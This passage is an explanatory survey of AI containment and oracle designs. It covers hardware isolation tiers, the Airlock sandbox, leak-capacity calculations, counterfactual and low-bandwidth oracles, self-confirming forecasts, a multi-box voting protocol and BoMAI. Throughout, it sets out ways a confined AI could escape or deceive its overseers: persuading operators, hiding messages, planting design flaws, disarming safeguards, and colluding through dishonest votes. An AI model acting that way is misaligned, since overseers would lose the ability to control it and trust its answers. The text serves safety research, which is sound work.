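| Standard | It may use all its permitted connections |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts its connections or records more of its activity |
| Severed | It loses all connections, but its processors stay on for inspection |
| Offline | Processors lose power, and switches physically disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | Equipment damages the cables, so that people have to replace them |
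| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation |

The hypervisor can only move the model to a stricter isolation level. Seven administrators can move it in either direction, with three votes needed to tighten isolation and five to loosen it. A machine that had manipulated four administrators therefore couldn't loosen its restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them, but one that had manipulated five could do both. Any three administrators could also destroy a machine that was behaving well. If the hypervisor loses contact with the administrators' console, the system goes offline automatically.

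The trusted base includes the processors, the hypervisor, the cut-off equipment and a detector of misbehavior. Mickens and colleagues recommend a mathematical proof that the hypervisor's software is correct, but they do not specify how the detector would work. This is a serious gap, because the cut-offs help only if the detector or enough administrators recognize the danger in time. The design has no prototype, so nobody has measured how much it would slow a model down. Mickens and colleagues expect it to make models more expensive to run, and suggest that the law reduce the liability of companies that use it.

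### Airlock: a supervisor the agent cannot reach

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the escape of AI agents from software sandboxes. These agents run programs and use files and passwords on people's behalf, and some have already escaped through configuration mistakes and bugs. The paper cites an OpenAI report of several such escapes during training.

Airlock runs an agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a real one. The hardware protects the memory of both, even from the real computer's operating system. All of the agent's network and file operations must go through the supervisor. The agent receives only fake passwords, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests. The supervisor also sends its records to an external ledger, where entries can be added but not changed. Even if the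 agent took complete control of its own virtual machine, it could not rewrite the supervisor's rules or erase the records.

This guarantee requires trust in the hardware, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's virtual machine, including a Linux kernel, but not in the real computer's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and acknowledge that an agent could still signal to a malicious operating system through timing or the load on shared hardware. Airlock does not check whether a permitted request is harmful.

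Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much Airlock slows an agent. No commercial processor yet had the hardware features they needed, so they used a development board that imitates those features in software. The data transfer rate between programs was 51% to 70% lower across the two virtual machines than within a single one. But on 12 typical agent tasks, the average time rose only from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the language model. Adding the external ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds. This loss of usefulness is small compared with that of Turchin's scheme, but the protection is also narrower.

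Airlock relies on refusing requests, not on an emergency cut-off. The user writes the policy before the agent starts and the supervisor applies it without consulting anyone, so the important decision comes before the agent has done anything suspicious.

### Known leaks and unknown physics

These designs can exclude only the channels their builders know about. One argument against physical isolation is that a machine much better at physics than people might discover an effect unknown to science and use it to send signals through any shield. No test could rule this out, because people build instruments to detect effects they already know or suspect.

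The evolved circuits give this argument little support, because nothing in either experiment pointed to new physics. Bird and Layzell do conclude that an unconstrained search may exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behavior, and they had trouble explaining exactly how the oscillators worked. They could name only a possible cause, stray capacitance, for the way Thompson's circuit kept time. But radio reception and electromagnetic coupling were familiar effects that the circuit designers' models left out.

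Engineers can measure familiar effects and calculate how much information they could carry. Suppose that a machine's radio signal has a bandwidth B of 1 MHz and reaches a receiver outside with a power S equal to that of the background noise N. The standard formula for the capacity of such a channel is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

which gives a million bits per second. A shield that cuts the signal's power by a factor of a million reduces this to about 1.4 bits per second. One that cuts it by a factor of 100 million leaves about 0.014.

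Turchin observes that a large program is hard to smuggle out through a slow connection, and puts the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at about 175 gigabytes. Sending a copy would take about four hours at 100 million bits per second and some 30,000 years at 1.4 bits per second. Even at the slower rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take only about three minutes.

Limiting the length of each run also limits how much it can leak. A one-hour run could leak about 52 bits through the stronger shield. If the developers also reset the hardware between runs, as Babcock and colleagues require, the machine would have trouble continuing a message from one run to the next. If they fix the number of runs, they could also state in advance the most that this channel could leak.

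Such a calculation covers only measured signals, so it can't refute the argument from unknown physics. That argument defeats any claim of perfect isolation, and it is stronger the more capable the machine is. The room built for an episodic agent is meant to remove the machine's motive to reach outside. This would make it pointless for the machine to search for new physics, but only if the causal link missing from the diagram is also missing in reality.

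But the argument gives no reason to leave out a shield that works against known effects, and it doesn't help anyone choose between two shields. The kind of failure it involves is also unlike those developers have seen. The escapes Abdollahi and colleagues describe needed only configuration mistakes and software bugs, which are much easier to find than a new law of physics.

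## Oracle AI: a machine that may only answer questions

Shielding and separate processors do not restrict the answers a machine is supposed to give. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, a machine that can act only by answering people's questions. It has no limbs or network connection and is kept in a sealed container. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted machine, but still dangerous.

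A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why the design is worth studying anyway. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in a machine that acts on its own, and each would call only its own version safe. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This definition is far shorter than a full description of human values, so a safe oracle should be much easier to build, according to the paper.

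The description is short in ordinary language but would be longer in code. To program a machine to stay in its box, its designers have to define what counts as the machine. According to the same paper, the definition would have to cover copies of the machine's code, slightly altered copies, other programs that behave like it, and groups of programs that together behave like it. The machine would also need concepts of space, time and causation that match its designers'.

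### The operator as part of the boundary

An answer affects the world through whoever reads it:

machine's answer → operator's beliefs → operator's actions → outside world

An oracle's answers influence the world through its operator, so the operator is part of the boundary. A harmful answer can still have an effect this way when the walls, shielding and cut-off switches all work perfectly.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes several ways this could happen. The machine could talk the operator into releasing it, perhaps by promising an end to poverty and disease. It could supply a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw. It could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. The operator would usually have to break a rule to release the machine, but an operator who follows every rule can still pass on a flawed design or come to depend on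 the machine.

The operator's powers are therefore part of the boundary's design. An operator who can unlock the container poses a greater risk than one who can only copy answers into a notebook. Guillotine reduces this risk by requiring five of seven administrators to agree before anyone loosens the isolation. The operators are also part of the trusted base, although nobody can verify a person the way a programmer can verify software.

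### The precautions and their gaps

Engineers understand physical security best. The companion paper suggests a Faraday cage with inert gas or a vacuum inside, explosives that a person can set off, and a concrete bunker around everything. It recommends simple barriers over complex ones, since an oracle might hack an advanced lock through a blinking light but cannot break through a wall. These measures do not stop the oracle from acting through its operator.

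Resetting the oracle between runs hinders long plans, but the people outside remember what it told them. If Monday's answer changes what the operator asks on Tuesday, the new question contains information about that answer. The companion paper argues that a superintelligent machine could infer a great deal from any question, and that its designers could not calculate how much they had revealed. It therefore concludes that limits on the oracle's input are unlikely to help much.

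Limits on output do more to contain an oracle, because they cap how much information each answer can carry. An oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, per question. If it may state a probability to three significant figures, it has roughly 1,000 possible replies and can convey up to about 10 bits. Short answers slow down any attempt at persuasion, but they also force the operator to ask more questions, and every question gives the machine another chance to pass on part of a message. A short answer can also cause harm if it is wrong, as when the oracle falsely answers "yes" to the question of whether a drug is safe.

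Another precaution is to ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time. The operators then check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot know which answers will be checked and lie only in the others. According to the companion paper, a thousand thorough checks would give a good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness however many questions people asked. If all thousand answers were correct, the operators could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of its answers were false. But an oracle that lies only once in 100,000 answers has a 99% chance of passing the same test, and a single lie may be enough to cause serious harm. The restriction also excludes the questions that people most need a superintelligent machine to answer.

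Operators could instead put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate with each other. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one, so the truth may be the easiest answer for them to agree on. According to the companion paper, this works best if the oracles differ a good deal and don't know each other's motives. The method also conflicts with limits on output, because if a question has only two possible answers, any two oracles that lie will give the same one.

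Traps are less promising. Developers could leave something valuable that the oracle is forbidden to touch, such as extra computing resources, and see whether it takes it. According to the paper, this test is important early in development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognize such an obvious trap.

#### Utility indifference

Armstrong and colleagues also consider changing what the oracle wants. Under utility indifference, designers adjust the machine's score so that it gains and loses nothing from a particular event, such as its own destruction. Let V(a) be the score the machine expects from plan a if nobody destroys it, and p(a) the probability that plan a leads somebody to destroy it. The designers add a compensation: if the machine is destroyed, its score is still V(a). The expected score is then

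[1 − p(a)] V(a) + p(a) V(a) = V(a)

The probability of destruction cancels out, so the machine has no reason to raise or lower it.

In an invented example, honest answers earn the machine 8 points and a successful escape earns 10. There is a 50% chance that the operator notices an escape attempt and sets off explosives, which leaves the machine with nothing, so an attempt is worth 5 points on average. If the machine can secretly disarm the explosives for a one-point penalty, disarming them and then escaping earns 9, and an ordinary optimizer would do that. An indifferent machine wouldn't give up a point to disarm them, but it would value the escape attempt at 10 points instead of 5. The explosives would stay armed but would no longer deter it from trying to escape.

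The method also requires a machine with an explicit scoring rule that designers can edit. According to the companion paper, teaching a machine safe behavior through rewards is easier than writing that behavior down as a formula, but it makes checking what the machine has learned much harder.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

David Chalmers considered a stricter container in 2010. Developers would create the machine inside a simulated world whose laws were designed to let nothing out. Chalmers argued that a perfectly leakproof world is impossible, or at least pointless, because a machine is useful or interesting only if it has some effect on people. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the simulation, which then affects them.

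Chalmers then argued that a superintelligence in conversation with people could work out what to say to get itself released. Even without a conversation, one that had read human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to open the simulation. Designers would therefore also have to keep information about people out, which they could never do completely because the simulated world would itself contain clues about its makers. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would, but still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems.

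The first part of this argument is sound, since nobody can use a machine without learning something from it. But it doesn't follow that every leak is large enough for an escape. If an observer reads k bits and responds according to a fixed rule, the machine can cause at most 2ᵏ different responses. For example, if the observer reads a single bit, continuing the simulation after a 0 and deleting it after a 1, the machine cannot cause a third response, however intelligent it is. Designers can check both responses in advance, but they cannot check the responses to every possible 20-word message, since a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows up to 10⁶⁰ such messages.

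A small leak isn't always safe, though. If the rule is to release any machine that passes a test of good behavior, one bit is enough for it to escape, and a machine that guessed the rule would behave well until it was out. Chalmers's plan carries this risk because developers would gradually give more access to systems that seemed to have the right properties. So the danger depends on both how much information the observers receive and what they may do with it.

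In *The Singularity*, a later reply to critics, Chalmers says that the greatest danger of leakage comes from observed simulations. He imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes unattended and gather statistics only at the end. Averaging over millions of runs would give any single inhabitant very little influence over what the observer sees, but it would also be a poor way to design a drug.

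### The AI-box games

Chalmers and the companion paper both cite a series of role-playing games as evidence that a machine could talk its way out. Yudkowsky started them in 2002 in response to people who said they could always refuse to release a machine, whatever it said. He played the AI, and the other player was the gatekeeper. They talked in a private chat channel for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper received a payment for keeping the AI in the box.

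Nathan Russell played the first game in March 2002, for $10, and David McFadzean played the second in July, for $20. Both released the AI. After people offered thousands of dollars, Yudkowsky played three more games for much larger sums. He won the first and lost the other two, which gave him three wins in five games.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down the rules. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything real, such as money after the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count, and neither does getting a dangerous blueprint accepted, although a real machine might escape that way. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including just saying no, but has to keep talking until time is up. Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

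The players have not published transcripts of these games, so nobody else can judge why the gatekeepers gave in or whether the same approach would work on others. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The five games weren't a random sample, because one person played the AI every time, the gatekeepers volunteered, and Yudkowsky stopped after two losses. Even with a random sample, three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Both losses came when more money was at stake, which might mean that the gatekeepers resisted harder. But if the three wins had fallen at random among the five games, both lower-stakes games would have been wins 30% of the time.

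The games show that someone who feels sure of refusing may still give in. They are weak evidence of how often a real operator would do so. A superintelligent machine might be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but a real operator would also know that releasing it could cause a catastrophe, whereas the gatekeepers knew there was nothing in the box.

### How far language models persuade people

Controlled experiments provide better evidence on persuasion, though none of those below asked anyone to release a machine. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk with one of 19 language models. The models tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions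 by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The estimated effect of combining the most persuasive models and methods was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original effect.

One of the methods resembles what a confined optimizer might do. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. A confined machine could search through many more replies, but it isn't clear how much more persuasive that would make it.

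The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructions to present facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or moral appeals, and knowing personal details about the participant added less than one point. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. An operator who checks every fact would catch many errors, but a one-sided selection of true statements could still mislead them.

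A machine can persuade people even when they know it is a machine. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on experiments, run before national elections, in which participants knew they would be talking with an AI. Short conversations moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States, changed how they said they would vote.

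Models have also improved relative to human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven earlier studies and found that models and people were about equally persuasive on average, with wide variation between studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested newer models against champion debaters and professional political canvassers in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The models moved opinions about 5 points more than these experts did, and had nearly three times the canvassers' effect on how much real money people gave to charity. This advantage disappeared when the models had to write at human speed and length. Limits on an oracle's output might therefore reduce its persuasiveness to that of an expert human, which is still considerable for an untrusted machine.

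A longer experiment found much weaker effects. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

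Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that the persuasiveness of models in studies carries over to the real world. Unlike a voter, an operator has to read what the machine writes as part of the job. But a laboratory can end any session in which the machine brings up its own release. The machine would then have to slip its arguments into answers about other things, and the eight-week experiment suggests that this works poorly, at least for chatbots and political opinions.

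These studies could overstate or understate how persuasive a superintelligent oracle would be. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, while an operator would have instructions, training and colleagues that could help them resist. However, the models were far from superintelligent, and the studies measured average shifts in opinion, while a machine needs to persuade only one operator with the power to release it. Later designs try to remove the machine's incentive to persuade, for example by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads.

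### Misuse and competition

An oracle that never deceives anyone can still do great harm if its owner asks for something harmful. In arguing that a safe oracle is easier to build, the companion paper remarks that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to the oracle's safety, but the two would ask it for very different things. An accurate oracle would explain how to make a weapon as reliably as how to make a vaccine, and containment does nothing about the owner's goals. A laboratory can refuse dangerous questions or require several people to approve each one, but this does not help if the laboratory's leaders want the weapon.

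Competitors are a problem even for a well-meaning owner. Chalmers thinks it is probably inevitable that somebody will build an unconfined machine of greater than human intelligence, however careful others are. He therefore doubts Yampolskiy's view that a confined machine should never be released, even if there is good reason to think it benign, because it would be better for the first unconfined machine to be benign.

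Even a project meant to stop careless competitors may fall behind them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine that would prevent others from building dangerous AI until people understood the risks. Chalmers objects that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary machine of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary machine would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready. An oracle may also fall behind if its resets, checks and committees slow development.

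One answer to this objection is that an oracle need not keep the world safe forever. A careful group with a lead of a year or two could use its oracle to learn how to build a machine with safe goals, then release that machine before its rivals caught up. The container would only have to hold until then. But the group would be relying on the oracle's advice about how to design its successor, and a dishonest oracle would gain most from an undetectable flaw in that design.

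## Oracles rewarded only for unread answers, and oracles with few possible answers

An oracle has a reason to manipulate its operator only if the operator's reaction can raise the oracle's score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs under the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one answer would get it released, earning it the highest possible reward. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when its answer goes unread, so it gains nothing by giving such an answer. The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list that contains no such answer.

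### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle answers questions about measurable things, such as a company's share price in three months. In most cases the operators end the episode, give the oracle a reward of zero, and only then read its answer. Occasionally a random event E, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits for the real outcome and gives the oracle a score. The reward is

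R = I × S(F, o)

where F is the outcome, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it really expects. A common choice is −(F − o)², a penalty that grows with the square of the error.

Let P(E) be the probability of an erasure. The oracle's average reward is then

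P(E) × (average score when E happens) + [1 − P(E)] × 0

The second term is zero whatever the oracle says. In the first term nobody has read the answer, so the answer cannot affect F. With the squared penalty, the average score when E happens is

−(variance of F given E) − (mean of F given E − o)²

The oracle controls only the last part, and it does best by setting o to the mean of F given E, so it predicts the world in which its answer goes unread. P(E) scales the reward for every possible answer equally, so the best answer stays the same even if P(E) is very small, as long as it is positive. A message that would persuade the operators to open the box earns nothing, because they read it only after the oracle's reward is already zero.

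Suppose one in 100 answers is erased, and a bank has a 5% chance of failing if no forecast appears. Its depositors think it is safer than that, so any published figure of 5% or more alarms them, and their withdrawals raise the chance of failure to 60%. A lower figure changes nothing. The counterfactual oracle reports 5%, which is correct if no forecast appears. But the operators read the report in 99 cases out of 100, and if they publish it, the withdrawals make it misleading to anyone who relies on it. Training doesn't correct the error, because the oracle is scored only on erased answers.

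An ordinary forecaster receives its score after publication. If q is the chance of failure by then, its average penalty is q(1 − q) + (q − o)².

| Published forecast | Chance of failure afterward | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.54 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 4% | 5% | 0.048 |

Only the 60% forecast is true once people have read it. But a forecaster that maximized only its score would forecast 4% or slightly more, because that keeps depositors calm, and the outcome is easier to predict when the bank will probably survive.

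Armstrong and O'Rourke used 26 fictional companies to demonstrate the gap between the world where a forecast is erased and the world where people read it. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. The only forecast that would come true if people read it was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A small neural network trained only on erased forecasts reached zero error on those, but not on forecasts that people read.

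Whether the gap matters depends on what people want to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the forecasts to prove wrong, because a useful warning leads somebody to prevent the harm. They need a prediction of what would happen without the warning. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer already knows that its premise, that nobody will read it, is false. People consult an oracle to act on its answer, so a prediction of what happens if nobody reads it usually doesn't describe the situation they will face.

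### Forecasts that bring about their own outcome

The obvious alternative is to ask for a forecast that will still be true after publication. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, proved that such a forecast exists if people's reactions change smoothly with the number they read. But there may be several such forecasts, and a forecaster that maximizes its score may choose none of them.

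Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is out. In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

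The subtracted term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these three forecasts are self-confirming. Under the squared penalty, the average penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. A forecast of 100% has an average penalty of only 0.054, lower than any self-confirming forecast, because it makes a bank run 94.6% likely and such a likely event is easy to predict. An AI that maximized its score would therefore forecast a bank run with certainty and largely cause one.

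Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, where exactly one honest forecast exists and a dishonest one scores better. If a question has only two possible outcomes and there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, a specially designed rule can make the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But the rule has to penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, and a model trained with it might forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can remove the error. In simulations of 948 random worlds with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

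A different training method avoids rewarding influence. At each step, developers fit the forecast to the outcome that the previous forecast produced, and the AI gets no credit for having changed that outcome. In the bank example, training that starts with a forecast below 60% ends at 10%, and training that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The final forecast is honest, and the AI did not select it for its score, but whether the bank suffers a run depends on where the training happened to start.

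Heitzig wants to remove this arbitrary choice by having the oracle report a range. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the outcome with no forecast to the self-confirming value that people would reach by asking repeatedly. For the fictional company, it would be 6 to 10.5. A fixed rule determines both ends, so the oracle has nothing to choose. But to apply the rule, the oracle has to know how people would react to reports it never makes, and real outcomes show only how they reacted to the report it made. The range can also be too wide to help. In Heitzig's example of a startup whose chance of success depends on the forecast, a version of the rule that includes every self-confirming value gives a range of 10% to 90%.

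Other proposals change what the forecasters compete for or what they predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts several predictors in zero-sum competition, where one gains only what the others lose. If a predictor made the world easier to predict, its rivals would benefit too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies forecasts that depend on a stated condition. For example, a forecast might give one probability that a bank fails if a regulator steps in and another if it doesn't, but people could later check only the one whose condition was met.

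### How the path to the reward can reopen

If the counterfactual oracle optimizes only its reward for the current question, it has no reason to manipulate anyone, even when erasures are rare. But rare erasures hardly deter an oracle that also gives slight weight to some outside goal. If a false answer loses it 1 point when an erasure happens, and erasures happen once in 100 questions, it loses 0.01 points on average by lying. Any outside benefit worth more than that makes the lie worthwhile. Erasing half the answers raises the expected loss to 0.5 points, but the operators then lose half their answers.

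In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe how training might produce such goals. An oracle could learn to maximize its total accuracy over all future questions, which would give it a reason to steer people toward asking many easy ones. In training, where its answers don't affect later questions, it would behave exactly like an oracle that maximizes accuracy only on the current question. They think training may well normally produce the safer oracle, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

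The design does not need a machine that pursues rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, concludes that a plain sequence predictor can be counterfactual too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and try to keep a predictor from developing preferences at all. They would train it on a fixed set of data and never let the effects of its published answers influence that training. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error and the training does not favor them by accident. They argue for both conditions but have not tested them on a working system.

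Operators must also go without an erased answer, even when they need it badly and want to ask the question again, perhaps in different words. Rubi and Johannes point out that if they did ask again, the oracle would receive its score in a world where people had read nearly the same answer, and training would begin to reward self-confirming forecasts. The scoring system is another weak point, because it reads the erased answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can't manipulate this system, which is easier to believe if the answer is a single number than if it is a long text that might exploit a bug.

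The scoring system must also be able to measure the outcome. An oracle has an incentive to predict accurately whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. If researchers asked 10,000 such questions and one answer in 100 was erased, they would have to run about 100 trials without seeing the oracle's answers. Some important questions don't fit this method. A group that wanted an oracle's help in designing a safe successor would need an automatic way to measure whether the design was safe, and if it had one, it would already have solved much of the problem.

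Even if all this works, another oracle can make self-confirming forecasts possible again. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer but people did read the other's. If both make the same self-confirming forecast, each is making the best possible prediction given the other's answer.

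The fictional company shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that two oracles forecast its profit, that each has its own one-in-100 erasures, and that investors react in the same way to whichever forecast they see. When one oracle's answer disappears, the other's is public 99 times out of 100. The best forecast x for both oracles then satisfies

x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6

which gives about 10.4. A single counterfactual oracle would have said 6, and the fully self-confirming forecast is 10.5, so a second oracle removes nearly all of the design's effect. The two companies could solve this by erasing both answers at the same time. But they would have to coordinate every time their questions overlapped, as would anyone else with such an oracle.

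### Choosing from a fixed list

People read and use the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the oracle is rewarded, so it still has an incentive to influence them. Its safety depends on limiting how much it can tell them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the oracle is given a list of companies and picks the one whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. Its reward is 1 if that company comes first, 0 if it comes last, and between 0 and 1 otherwise.

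If the list has 1,024 entries, each answer carries at most 10 bits (log₂ 1,024), and a hundred answers carry up to 1,000 bits. If each entry stood for a common word, the hundred answers could spell out a 100-word message to anyone who knew the code. Even without a code, a machine that remembered its earlier answers could mislead the operators by recommending a supplier one week and a contractor the next, when each choice might look sensible but the combination was dangerous.

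For this reason Armstrong and O'Rourke require that the oracle's objective depend only on its next answer, not on the state of the world many questions later. Erasing its memory also helps, but Rubi and Johannes suggest that some machines might coordinate with their copies without memory, by treating their own choices as evidence of what the copies will choose.

Splitting a question between two oracles creates the same danger. Suppose the designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. If they can't, the two halves may together form a dangerous answer that neither oracle could have given alone.

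People have to vet the list before the oracle chooses from it. At five minutes per entry, 1,024 entries take about 85 hours. At that rate, checking every ordered pair of answers for dangerous combinations would take one person more than 40 working years. The vetters also have to judge what will happen when somebody acts on an entry, not just whether the words are harmless. If the list contains a drug that causes slow liver damage and the vetters don't know this, the oracle can recommend it with a 10-bit answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody knows that length, and it depends on what the readers are prepared to do.

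Because people read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, its forecasts can again be self-confirming. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which announcing the best answer doesn't change which answer is best. Asking which of 50 bridges will fail first would not qualify, because engineers would repair the bridge the oracle named. A counterfactual oracle would suit that question better. But the low-bandwidth oracle can answer some questions that no automatic system could score. For example, a foundation choosing among research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better the foundation judges the oracle's choice to have turned out.

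### Superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* replaces the human reader with other machines. Each isolated superintelligence may request changes to its own hardware or software, or submit a proof that it is aligned, meaning that it has the goals people would want. The others vote on whether to allow the changes and whether the proof is valid. The machines can read one another's submissions but not votes. They can also report hidden messages, and the system terminates any machine they find guilty of sending one. Voting correctly earns reputation, and a machine with a high reputation and an accepted proof is released.

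The protocol looks for the largest group of machines that usually agree with one another and treats its majority as the truth, so no person decides which votes are correct. The argument for this is that very different superintelligences that can't communicate could reach lasting agreement only by telling the truth. It relies on an analogy to students who miss an exam and blame a flat tire. If the professor separates them and asks which tire it was, honest students will agree and liars probably won't.

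A theorem supports the claim. Suppose there are ten machines, and each honest one votes wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two honest machines then agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of votes. The theorem assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. Under these assumptions, the chance of failing to identify the honest group exactly after 200 votes is at most about 1%.

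The protocol depends mainly on its assumption about dishonest pairs, and there is little reason to believe it. The question of which tire was flat has four possible answers, but a vote has only two, so any two machines that vote wrongly agree. Machines that approved every proof would also always agree without communicating, and the protocol assumes that they all want to be released. If six of the ten machines approved every proof, they would form the largest consistent group, and the four honest machines would lose reputation for disagreeing with them.

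A more patient machine could vote honestly 99% of the time and dishonestly only when it mattered. It would agree with an honest machine on about 81% of votes instead of 82%, so the protocol would almost certainly count it as honest. Machines that had learned from the same human texts might also agree because they make the same mistakes, whereas the theorem requires honest machines to make mistakes independently.

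An alignment proof passed between the machines also leaves far more room for a hidden message than a choice from a list does, because it is a text in ordinary language with a description of the author's hardware and software attached. The protocol relies on the argument that a hidden message cannot be received without being detected. But an accomplice that understands the message has no reason to report it, and the honest machines may never notice it. The description of the author's software could even let one machine simulate another and predict its votes. The protocol therefore denies every machine unrestricted access to a large memory at the start, although the machines may later vote to approve hardware changes.

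As an extra precaution, designers could run several independent groups and release nothing until a candidate from each group had examined every other group's records. A single honest candidate could then block a bad release, but this doesn't help if every group has rewarded the same kind of dishonesty.

By its own account, the protocol doesn't explain how to make the superintelligences different enough from one another, and running many of them requires a great deal of computing power. Using many boxes can also greatly increase the risk of escape. If each box has an independent 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of ten will fail is about 18%. If none of the machines can align itself, the protocol runs forever without releasing any of them. But if a dishonest group dominates the voting, it can release a superintelligence without any person having checked the proof.

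## The sealed room: an agent with nothing to gain outside it

Cohen and colleagues wanted a machine whose answers people could always read, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads. Their 2020 design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), locks the reader in a room with the machine until the scoring is over.

### The room and its door

BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step it shows a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is "myopic", meaning that it chooses its actions to maximize the total reward of the current episode and ignores reward from later episodes.

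The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer ends the episode and sets the reward for every remaining step to zero before the door unlocks. A time limit ends any episode that would otherwise go on forever. The next episode starts only when an operator is back inside with the door locked.

The operator is there to score the agent's work, not to guard the agent. If a program can score the task, it can also give the rewards, so the design needs a person only for tasks that nobody knows how to score automatically, such as judging a research proposal.

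The causal graph for two episodes looks like this:

- action in episode 1 → room → reward in episode 1
- room → outside world → room in episode 2 → reward in episode 2

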